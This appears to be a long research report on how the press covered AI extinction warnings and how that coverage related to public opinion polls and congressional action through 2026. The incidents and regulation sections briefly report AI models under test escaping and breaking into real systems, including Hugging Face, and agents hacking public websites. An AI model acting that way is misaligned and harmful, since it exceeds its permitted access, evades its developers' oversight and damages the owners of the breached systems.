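Studies of AI coverage use "hype" in two senses. Vicsek and colleagues use it to mean extravagantly positive expectations, so by their definition a story that AI will kill everyone is the opposite of hype. Other scholars use "doomsday hype" for stories that combine huge expectations of AI's power with catastrophe, which includes that same story. Critics who call extinction warnings a sales pitch are using the second sense, so a study that finds little hype in the first sense doesn't contradict them.

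"Risk" is an even vaguer word. The table shows how much the results depend on what the researchers counted, even in the first four rows, which cover overlapping periods.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| AI articles with any danger-related language, in the six months after ChatGPT (Ryazanov and colleagues) | 44.8% |
| AI articles that reported any harm, in 27 countries (Allaham and colleagues) | 38% |
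| Articles on existential risk, out of those that reported harm (same study) | 7.2% |
| Articles on existential risk, out of all AI articles (same study) | 2.8% |
| Apocalyptic frames, out of all frames, before ChatGPT (Zai and colleagues) | 4% |

The top row includes articles about students who cheat. A critic of the press could still accurately quote it as proof of alarmism, and a defender could do the same with the 2.8% to argue the opposite.

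The method of coding can also reverse a result. Zai and colleagues had people and software code the same articles, and both methods found that progress was the leading frame. But people rated most of the statements about progress and about the economy as favourable to AI, while the software rated most of them as unfavourable. The software relied on combinations of words without their context, so it might rate an article about AI that spots tumours early as negative because the article is full of words about disease. Some studies that report growing negativity use roughly this kind of software. Their results may still be right, but they are easier to trust if people have checked the software's ratings of tone.

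Headlines can make coverage look more alarmed than full articles do, as they did with Claude's blackmail test. A researcher who coded only the eight headlines about the test would have recorded seven or eight as alarming, although several of the articles were careful. Roe and Perkins coded headlines, and Vicsek and colleagues coded whole articles, so their results would likely differ somewhat even for the same newspaper. Headlines are arguably the better guide to what people see, because many never open the article.

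There is little evidence that tabloids emphasize AI's dangers more than elite papers do. Vicsek and colleagues studied elite papers before ChatGPT's release and found little about catastrophe. Ryazanov and colleagues studied popular free sites, some of them tabloids, and found more coverage of danger after its release. Because both the outlets and the period differed, these studies can't show how much each contributed. Zai and colleagues sampled four tabloids and four quality papers but published only the combined results, so the two groups can't be compared. Elite papers also differ considerably from one another. Benefits dominated 58% of the Wall Street Journal's articles and 29% of the Washington Post's.

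The last explanation is timing, which may matter most for catastrophe claims because they tend to come in bursts after a resignation or an open letter. Suppose a newspaper prints 20 articles about AI in an ordinary week and rarely mentions extinction. Then a well-known scientist resigns with a warning, and for one week the paper prints 60 articles, 40 of them about extinction.

| Period | Articles about AI | About extinction | Share |
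|---|---|---|---|
| 51 ordinary weeks | 1,020 | 10 | 1% |
| The week of the resignation | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| The whole year | 1,080 | 50 | 4.6% |

Extinction was a marginal subject over the whole year, but four-fifths of everything the newspaper printed about it appeared in one week. A reader who remembers that week would correctly recall heavy coverage. If heavy coverage affects what people think important, that week may matter more than the annual average. An annual count also gives a front-page story and a paragraph on page 20 the same weight.

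None of the main studies gives a weekly count of catastrophe claims. Allaham and colleagues could have produced one, since their sample spans the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, but they pooled almost three years of articles. Their conclusion that news coverage focuses more on present, tangible risks than on extinction is fair for the period as a whole, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the first week of June 2023.

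### What nobody has counted

None of these samples extends past October 2024, so they miss the 2025 superintelligence statement, the blackmail headlines and all of 2026, when the warnings of Coxon and Gates were in the news. No one appears to have counted the coverage from September 2026 yet.

Media critics have instead given their impressions of that month's coverage. In the United States, Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* on the conservative site NewsBusters, complained that two of the three big evening newscasts had echoed "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse". He thought CBS had let viewers decide for themselves. In France, Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), called the coverage a media panic that delighted the industry. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* in the Irish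 Times, complained more mildly that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

Bonilla and Prévost both believe that the panic served AI companies, and Bonilla suspects a campaign for rules that would protect the biggest ones. Their agreement is suggestive, but critics write about coverage that annoys them and have less to say about calm newscasts. One of the three newscasts Bonilla compared did not fit his complaint, which shows why a count of coverage is necessary.

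The main studies all examine text, and their largest gap is television. American evening news still reaches millions of people, and a transcript would not capture a presenter's tone or a clip from *The Terminator*. The studies also leave out online video, although the sponsored SciShow episode on AI probably had a larger audience than most of the 42,853 articles in the largest sample.

Most of the research covers only English-language news, although Zai and colleagues included German-language papers, and Magalhães and Smit included one Dutch and one Brazilian paper. Allaham and colleagues had no outlets from Latin America, and their articles from Asia and Africa are all in English. None of the large samples could have included the Danish headline that AI will kill us in three years, regardless of when it was published.

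Paywalls also skew which articles researchers study. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they sought for the 27-country study, because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription. Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription sites such as the New York Times because their articles are hard to collect and raise legal and ethical questions. Vicsek and colleagues chose the Times and two other subscription papers for their reputation, reach and influence on American public debate. These last two studies, one of free outlets and one of subscription papers, covered different years and followed different rules.

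A researcher could fill much of the gap for September 2026 with existing methods. They would have to count coverage daily, code headlines and full texts separately, and distinguish misuse from loss of control. They would also need coverage from the same outlets in a quiet month for comparison, and people to check a sample of the software's coding. Broadcasts would be the hardest to collect.

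## What catastrophe coverage does to public opinion

The best way to find out whether news coverage of AI catastrophe changes people's minds is an experiment in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different headlines and then ask everyone the same questions. Any difference in the answers that is too large to be chance must come from the headlines. Counts of news stories show only what people could have read. Polls reach a broader public than experiments, but pollsters don't control what people have read beforehand.

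### The distraction hypothesis

Critics of extinction warnings argue that talk of future catastrophe draws concern away from harms AI causes now, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. They often worry about this more than about panic.

The strongest form of the distraction argument is that attention, time and money are limited. A newspaper has one front page, a legislature can pass only so many laws, and a foundation can spend each dollar once. If famous scientists' warnings about extinction take up more of these resources, less is left for people whom a biased system turned down for a job or whose faces appear in fake pornographic videos. Companies benefit because agreeing that superintelligence would be dangerous costs them nothing, while fixing products already on sale costs money. The argument could hold even if nobody planned the distraction and the warnings are true.

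Nature's editors took this side in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line and responds to it. Britain's House of Lords took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That paper adds that the immediate harms would fall most heavily on poorer countries.

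*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In this version, the talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from those harms. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it probably set off much of the extinction talk as well. More investment also needn't make anyone ignore present harms, since those harms damage companies' brands and so give companies their own reason to worry.

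### Testing it with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis on individual readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June, and nobody took part twice.

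Three groups each read five headlines with a few opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. The researchers started from real news stories but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in liveliness.

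Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. "Significant" means statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
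| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading five alarming headlines in a row made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction hypothesis held for individuals, the numbers in the other three rows should be negative, and only one is. That drop, 0.42 in May, narrowly missed statistical significance, and on its own could reasonably be taken as some support for the hypothesis. But the June experiment had more participants and found no such drop. In February, reading about extinction made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing immediate harm.

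Whichever headlines they read, people in the June experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the potential impact of both about equally, which is surprising if they took "existential" literally.

The experiments are good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make people worry less about other harms. They have much less bearing on the argument from scarcity, because editors have limited space on the front page, while participants can rate every harm nine out of ten. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also answered soon after reading, and by 2024 they had already lived through a year of extinction headlines. Hoes and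 Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, not of the first ones or of months of coverage.

Content analyses provide a rough check on whether editors let existential risk crowd out other coverage. It appeared in under 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, which seems too small a share to have displaced much else. But a count can't show what newspapers would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction.

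### Do frightening stories increase support for regulation?

A single frightening sentence has little effect on support for developing AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which one group read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Afterwards, 55% of that group supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who had not read the warning.

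Longer texts have larger effects. In May 2024 American researchers randomly assigned people to read a mock news article about AI's risks, a matching article about its benefits, or only a short definition of AI. They analysed answers from 3,036 people, who responded on seven-point scales. The article about risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, twice as much as the article about benefits raised them. It also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, and people agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI. The article about benefits didn't reduce support for regulation.

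These results often apply to catastrophe coverage only by analogy, because the article described medical errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write. A story about extinction might increase support for regulation more, or might seem too far-fetched to act on. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but set no minimum time for people who read only the definition, so the groups may have differed slightly in patience as well as in what they had read.

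The article about risks also lowered what the researchers call trust in science, by 0.22 points. They measured this by asking whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Someone who moves towards the second answer has become less optimistic about science, but may trust scientists who give warnings as much as before.

Another online experiment, on AI's environmental effects, also found that negative messages increased support for regulation. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. If the same is true of warnings about catastrophe, newsrooms may overestimate how much a scientist's name adds. But an unknown scientist in an experiment is hardly comparable to a Nobel laureate whom readers know as the "godfather of AI".

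### The polls of September 2026

After Coxon resigned and several company heads called for a slowdown, American pollsters repeatedly asked about extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) details the results of an online poll that Politico commissioned from the firm Public First. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. The polling company YouGov repeated an older question about the end of humanity and reported the results in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A few months earlier, Jain (2026) had reported a poll for the magazine The Argument in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

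| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September, 2,064 adults | How big the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
| YouGov | September | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
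| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September, adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

A campaigner could accurately quote the 73% and a sceptic the 27%. The gap comes largely from how the questions were worded. Jain's respondents had to call extinction likely, while Quinnipiac's had only to be "somewhat concerned" that a future system "could potentially" be a threat. A question about concern is also ambiguous. Two people who think extinction equally improbable may give opposite answers, because one judges by how bad it would be and the other by how unlikely it is.

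Answers about the likelihood of extinction also need to be interpreted with some caution. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion.

Some poll questions include a condition. Half of the 2,000 adults in a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025) thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect governments to require safeguards could agree without being worried. The institute campaigns for such rules, so a headline without the condition would suit its purposes.

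The answers a poll offers also matter. Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many of the people who chose Politico's pause would probably have accepted a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported in its headline that Americans want to slow AI's development "but not stop it", which fits this reading. It also reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

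But when Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Gates also ranked misuse above loss of control that month.

News outlets then exaggerated the polls, much as they exaggerate the warnings. The Express Tribune's headline on Politico's poll was that most Americans "see risk". Common Dreams' headline was *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore's (2026) was *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But the question was about the size of a risk, and 26% of respondents called it only moderate. People can see a moderate risk without being afraid of it. Without those 26%, the figure falls from 63% to 37%, which isn't a majority. Landymore did report that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

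Jain's headline weakens "likely" to "could" and describes people as not caring, when they had only left AI out of their top two issues.

### Did the coverage cause the concern?

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, the figure was 43%. Between the two polls, Hinton left Google, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the extinction statement, and the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park. If heavy coverage reliably made people fear extinction, concern should have risen over those months, but it fell slightly.

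MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported that 36% were concerned in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used almost the same wording. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adult citizens from 18 February to 1 March and found that 41% were concerned, but its question was about "a technology" instead of AI. Concern about extinction therefore did not climb steadily from 2023 to 2026, and much of the rise may have come in the last few months.

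By September the rise was entirely among liberals, whose concern had gone from 42% in 2023 to 61%. Concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The Economist/YouGov weekly poll (2026) of 1,401 registered voters, conducted from 18 to 21 September, found a similar divide. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

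Coverage alone can't easily explain that pattern. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones, at least up to 2024, so if exposure were all that mattered, conservatives should have become more worried. A more likely explanation is that people take cues from politicians they support. President Trump has dismissed the warnings, and Democrats may have grown more worried partly because he did. As recently as June 2025, Dror Walter, a communication researcher quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

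If YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* is right, American party politics can't be the whole explanation either. The partisan divide also varies from poll to poll. In Politico's, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

Other things changed at the same time as the coverage:

- AI systems really did misbehave. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and such an event could worry people even if the reporting were perfectly sober.
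- More people had tried AI. The share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In YouGov's earlier poll on threats to humanity, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it.
- Concern about AI in daily life was already growing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported this from a survey in June, with job losses among the main worries.

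A poll that asks the same question shortly before and after a burst of coverage gives a better idea of its effect, and Quinnipiac's comes closest to this. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected the reverse, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. So the September warnings don't seem to have altered people's general opinion of AI, though they may have changed what people think about extinction. Rethink Priorities' surveys from April and June 2023 likewise found almost no change in everyday worry.

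Interviewing the same people twice would be better still, because then a change can't come from having reached a different group. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed a panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and kept 93% of its members, but both rounds came before Coxon resigned. A third round that also asked people how much of the September coverage they had seen would show whether those who saw more of it changed their minds more. Even then, those people might have been more worried to begin with.

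On 8 October the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, published a poll on the pace of AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The results suggest people were still uneasy after the September headlines. We can't tell from them whether fear of extinction had lasted, because people may think AI is moving too fast for other reasons, such as worry about losing their jobs.

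### Fear with nothing to do

In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, though 27% thought it likely to end humanity. This casts some doubt on the idea that frightening coverage puts AI on the public's agenda. The voters answered in early summer, so asking the same question after September would be a useful test of whether coverage affects how important voters think AI is.

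Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, offers one explanation. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students alarming material about tetanus. Some students also got a campus map with the clinic marked and help planning a visit. About 28% of those students got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who got no such help. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on fear appeals, mostly about health. They found that frightening messages usually worked, and worked better when they described an effective action people could take. They found no sign that fear backfired when a message didn't offer such an action.

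People can respond to a health warning by visiting a clinic, but a reader who learns that AI may kill everyone has no similar step to take. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, mentioned the film *The Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

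Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the message and their own lives. These explanations are plausible, and Theusch's answer fits the last one. But Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025, before the largest wave of warnings. They also want to mobilise people, so by their standard a well-informed reader who does nothing counts as a failure, though a newspaper need not share that standard.

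Regulation could be the effective action that a catastrophe story offers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Stories that leave out what the scientists ask for, as many stories about the pause letter did, may therefore frighten readers without telling them about a remedy most of them would support.

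### Warnings that do not come true

People may also stop listening if warnings keep failing to come true. The best-known evidence comes from weather warnings and is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues later surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter.

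Neither result transfers easily to AI. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, so everyone soon knows whether the tornado came. Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades can't be tested before 2054, and humanity's survival until then wouldn't disprove it, because he considered survival the more likely outcome.

People can take a warning seriously even when they distrust the person giving it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, and only 26% called the warnings marketing. A false alarm might do little further damage to the executives' reputations but much more to the scientists', because people trust the scientists more.

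Headlines that add a date or drop a "could" make this risk worse because, unlike the original warning, they can be proved wrong. The Danish headline that AI will kill us in three years can be checked in November 2029. If people are still alive then, some readers will remember it as a prediction that Hinton got wrong.

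## How catastrophe coverage affects regulation

Lawmakers can act on a warning about AI even if few voters rank AI among their top issues. But it is hard to show that news coverage made them act. Lawmakers may have been preparing a bill for months before it appears a week after a famous warning, and a real incident may have prompted both. The evidence is better when a lawmaker cites the warning as a reason, or when the text of a bill changes after the warning. Even then, politicians choose which reasons to give in public, and they may have seen the warning on social media rather than in the news.

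September 2026 is the most useful case, because the warning, the coverage and the first political responses all came within about a week.

### Incidents and bills before the warning

AI systems had already alarmed Congress that summer. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had escaped and got into real computer systems without permission, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring.

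Several bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) also predated the warning. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set up a system of independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and a developer's duties would depend on its size. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, noted that the act would give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the June draft.

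On 3 August, Fortune's opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) claimed that Washington was getting closer to a federal framework "every day". That month, IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reported that Senator Mark Warner had introduced a bill on testing frontier models before release. On 24 August, two weeks before Coxon resigned, Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems because of the Hugging Face break-in.

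### The week of the warning

On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed. In Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger also admits that Anthropic has no plan yet. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

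Coxon started giving interviews the same day. He told Bret Baier of Fox News that there was "hard proof" that people don't know how to control very intelligent AI, and told Ari Melber of MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity. A Fox News column, *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), argued that the volume of coverage had fuelled the sense of crisis and that the journalists involved had little idea how serious the threat was.

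By Wednesday the posts had reached more than 100 million people. Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar planned to introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for national safety rules and wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now".

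On Thursday, when asked whether he had concerns about AI, President Trump said "I don't have any". The same day, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, might introduce a safety bill within a week. The next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that negotiators differed over how far the bill should go.

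*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Ted Lieu was promoting his bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" that lets a human turn an AI system off. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. The headline overstates the reaction, since Congress has 535 members and Solender found that its leaders showed little urgency.

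The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said on Sunday that Congress should "not smother American innovation". On Monday Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. Thune disagreed with Trump that day about the most advanced models, saying "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

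Amodei also published an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate a slower pace of development, an unusual request for lawmakers to receive from the head of a leading company. The proposal raised a legal problem because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that an earlier attempt to create an exemption had taken on new significance in the safety debate.

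### What Congress did next

Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier AI by early December. The table shows where the main proposals came from and what happened to them.

| Proposal | Before Coxon's post? | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, introduced 23 July | Still in the House in October |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's Senate bill | Yes, in draft | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
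| Kill-switch bill | Yes | Lieu still promoting it in mid-September |
| Pause and superintelligence ban | No | Sanders and Casar planned to introduce it |
| Select committee | Proposed that week | Left to the next Congress |
| Special session | No | House leaders planned no AI action before the election |
| SAFE AI Act | No | Outline published on 19 November |

The Senate bill seemed the most likely to pass. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. Under a "duty of care", the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*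 (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar said no committee would act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of an agreement. The bill's critics included safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell, who wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. So some of the resistance came from people who took the danger seriously and thought the bill was too weak.

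The House was no faster. Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 16 September, the House passed a bill on who pays for the electricity that data centres use.

The November election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, although AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, as Smith (2026) noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Trump can still veto their bills, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

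### Influence or sequence?

There is good evidence that the warnings made some lawmakers pay attention. Sanders defended his pause bill by saying that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Don Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and the "growing chorus of warnings from experts" as reasons for urgency. This was ten weeks after Coxon's post, so the effect on Beyer, at least, had outlasted the news coverage.

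The evidence that the warnings changed the content of any bill is much weaker. Most of the proposals already existed. Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life into" them, which is probably about right. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent a letter pressing for a vote on their bill to assess AI systems, and the passage Solender quoted was about AI agents that had hacked public websites. Jacobs also cited hacking, not extinction, in her statement on the SAFE AI Act.

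Journalists disagreed about what had drawn Congress's attention to AI. IAPP credited cyberattacks in its headline, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that Coxon's post had got three senators onto the same piece of legislation, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. But those senators were already drafting the bill when Coxon posted. The newspaper also called Cruz a co-sponsor of a bill that nobody had introduced.

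*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) offers one explanation for the post's unusual reach, which is that the Hugging Face break-in had given the public a tangible example of AI going rogue. If so, it may be a mistake to credit either the incidents or the warnings alone with moving Congress. An incident without a warning could have remained a technical story, and a warning without an incident might have faded as earlier ones did.

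The effect of the news coverage is even harder to isolate. Luna and Sanders responded within a day or so, on the same platform where Coxon had posted. Television probably has more influence on lawmakers who don't follow AI researchers on X, and on constituents who then call their offices, but nobody has measured either effect.

### What followed the warnings of 2023

The earlier wave of warnings led to faster action, though mostly by heads of government, who can act without a legislature. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. The documented influence on Biden was a film rather than news coverage. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, said Biden had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI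 as its villain and had found more to worry about.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how his administration then began removing regulation it saw as an obstacle in the race with China.

The link between the warnings and Britain's Bletchley summit is better documented. Sunak announced the summit about a week after the extinction statement and quoted the statement in his speech before the summit. He had met the heads of three leading AI companies before the statement appeared, so he didn't depend on newspapers for the idea. The countries at the summit acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not agree on any binding rules.

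Congress mostly held meetings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised private forums on AI that more than 60 senators attended, but the forums did not lead to a general AI law.

California got furthest with regulation. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that Hinton and Bengio supported. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against disasters such as mass-casualty attacks and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost when smaller ones could be dangerous too, though he didn't dismiss the danger. He then asked academic experts for advice, and their report influenced SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

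The scientists campaigned for SB 1047, so their influence on it is easy to document. The veto and the experts' report shaped the content of SB 53 more than any surge in news coverage did, and the bill became law more than two years after the 2023 warnings. SB 53 may also be the most lasting result of those warnings. The federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 mirrored the language of California's laws, including SB 53.

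### Hurried rules for the vivid scenario

Sensational coverage could harm policy by pushing lawmakers to quickly pass a rule aimed at a disaster they can picture from films or front pages, such as a killer virus or a machine that won't switch off. A slower inquiry might have found that the next disaster was more likely to look different.

Some of the draft bills lean towards the more vivid risks. Cruz said the Senate bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", though the incidents that summer had involved hacking. Anthropic's draft covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control. But it would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress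 a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's objection that these risks were "a little bit far afield" from recent incidents, none of which is known to have done harm on that scale.

A kill switch has a similar weakness. It could help against an AI system that escapes its owner's control, if the system hasn't copied itself elsewhere, but not against a terrorist who is using the system as intended and doesn't want to turn it off.

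Congress did not act hastily. Lawmakers had been working on the Great American AI Act before June, and the Senate talks stalled three weeks after the warning that supposedly started a panic. Most of the federal proposals also rely on general measures, such as audits and incident reports, which can reveal dangers nobody has imagined. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four events that the FRONTIER Act counts as critical safety incidents need not cause any harm.

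The best example of fast government action that year came from the executive branch. Over the summer, export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and the company. A process like that leaves little time to consult anyone. But the shutdown happened before the September coverage, and Politico's account, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, doesn't attribute it to alarming news.

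### Neglect of ordinary harms

The distraction hypothesis is more plausible for legislatures than for individual readers, because a committee has a limited number of hearings.

Several bills in Congress on catastrophic risk would also have overridden state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on this part of the Great American AI Act and on a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about advanced AI. Unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If such a bill passed, people could lose protection from everyday harms in return for rules about rare disasters.

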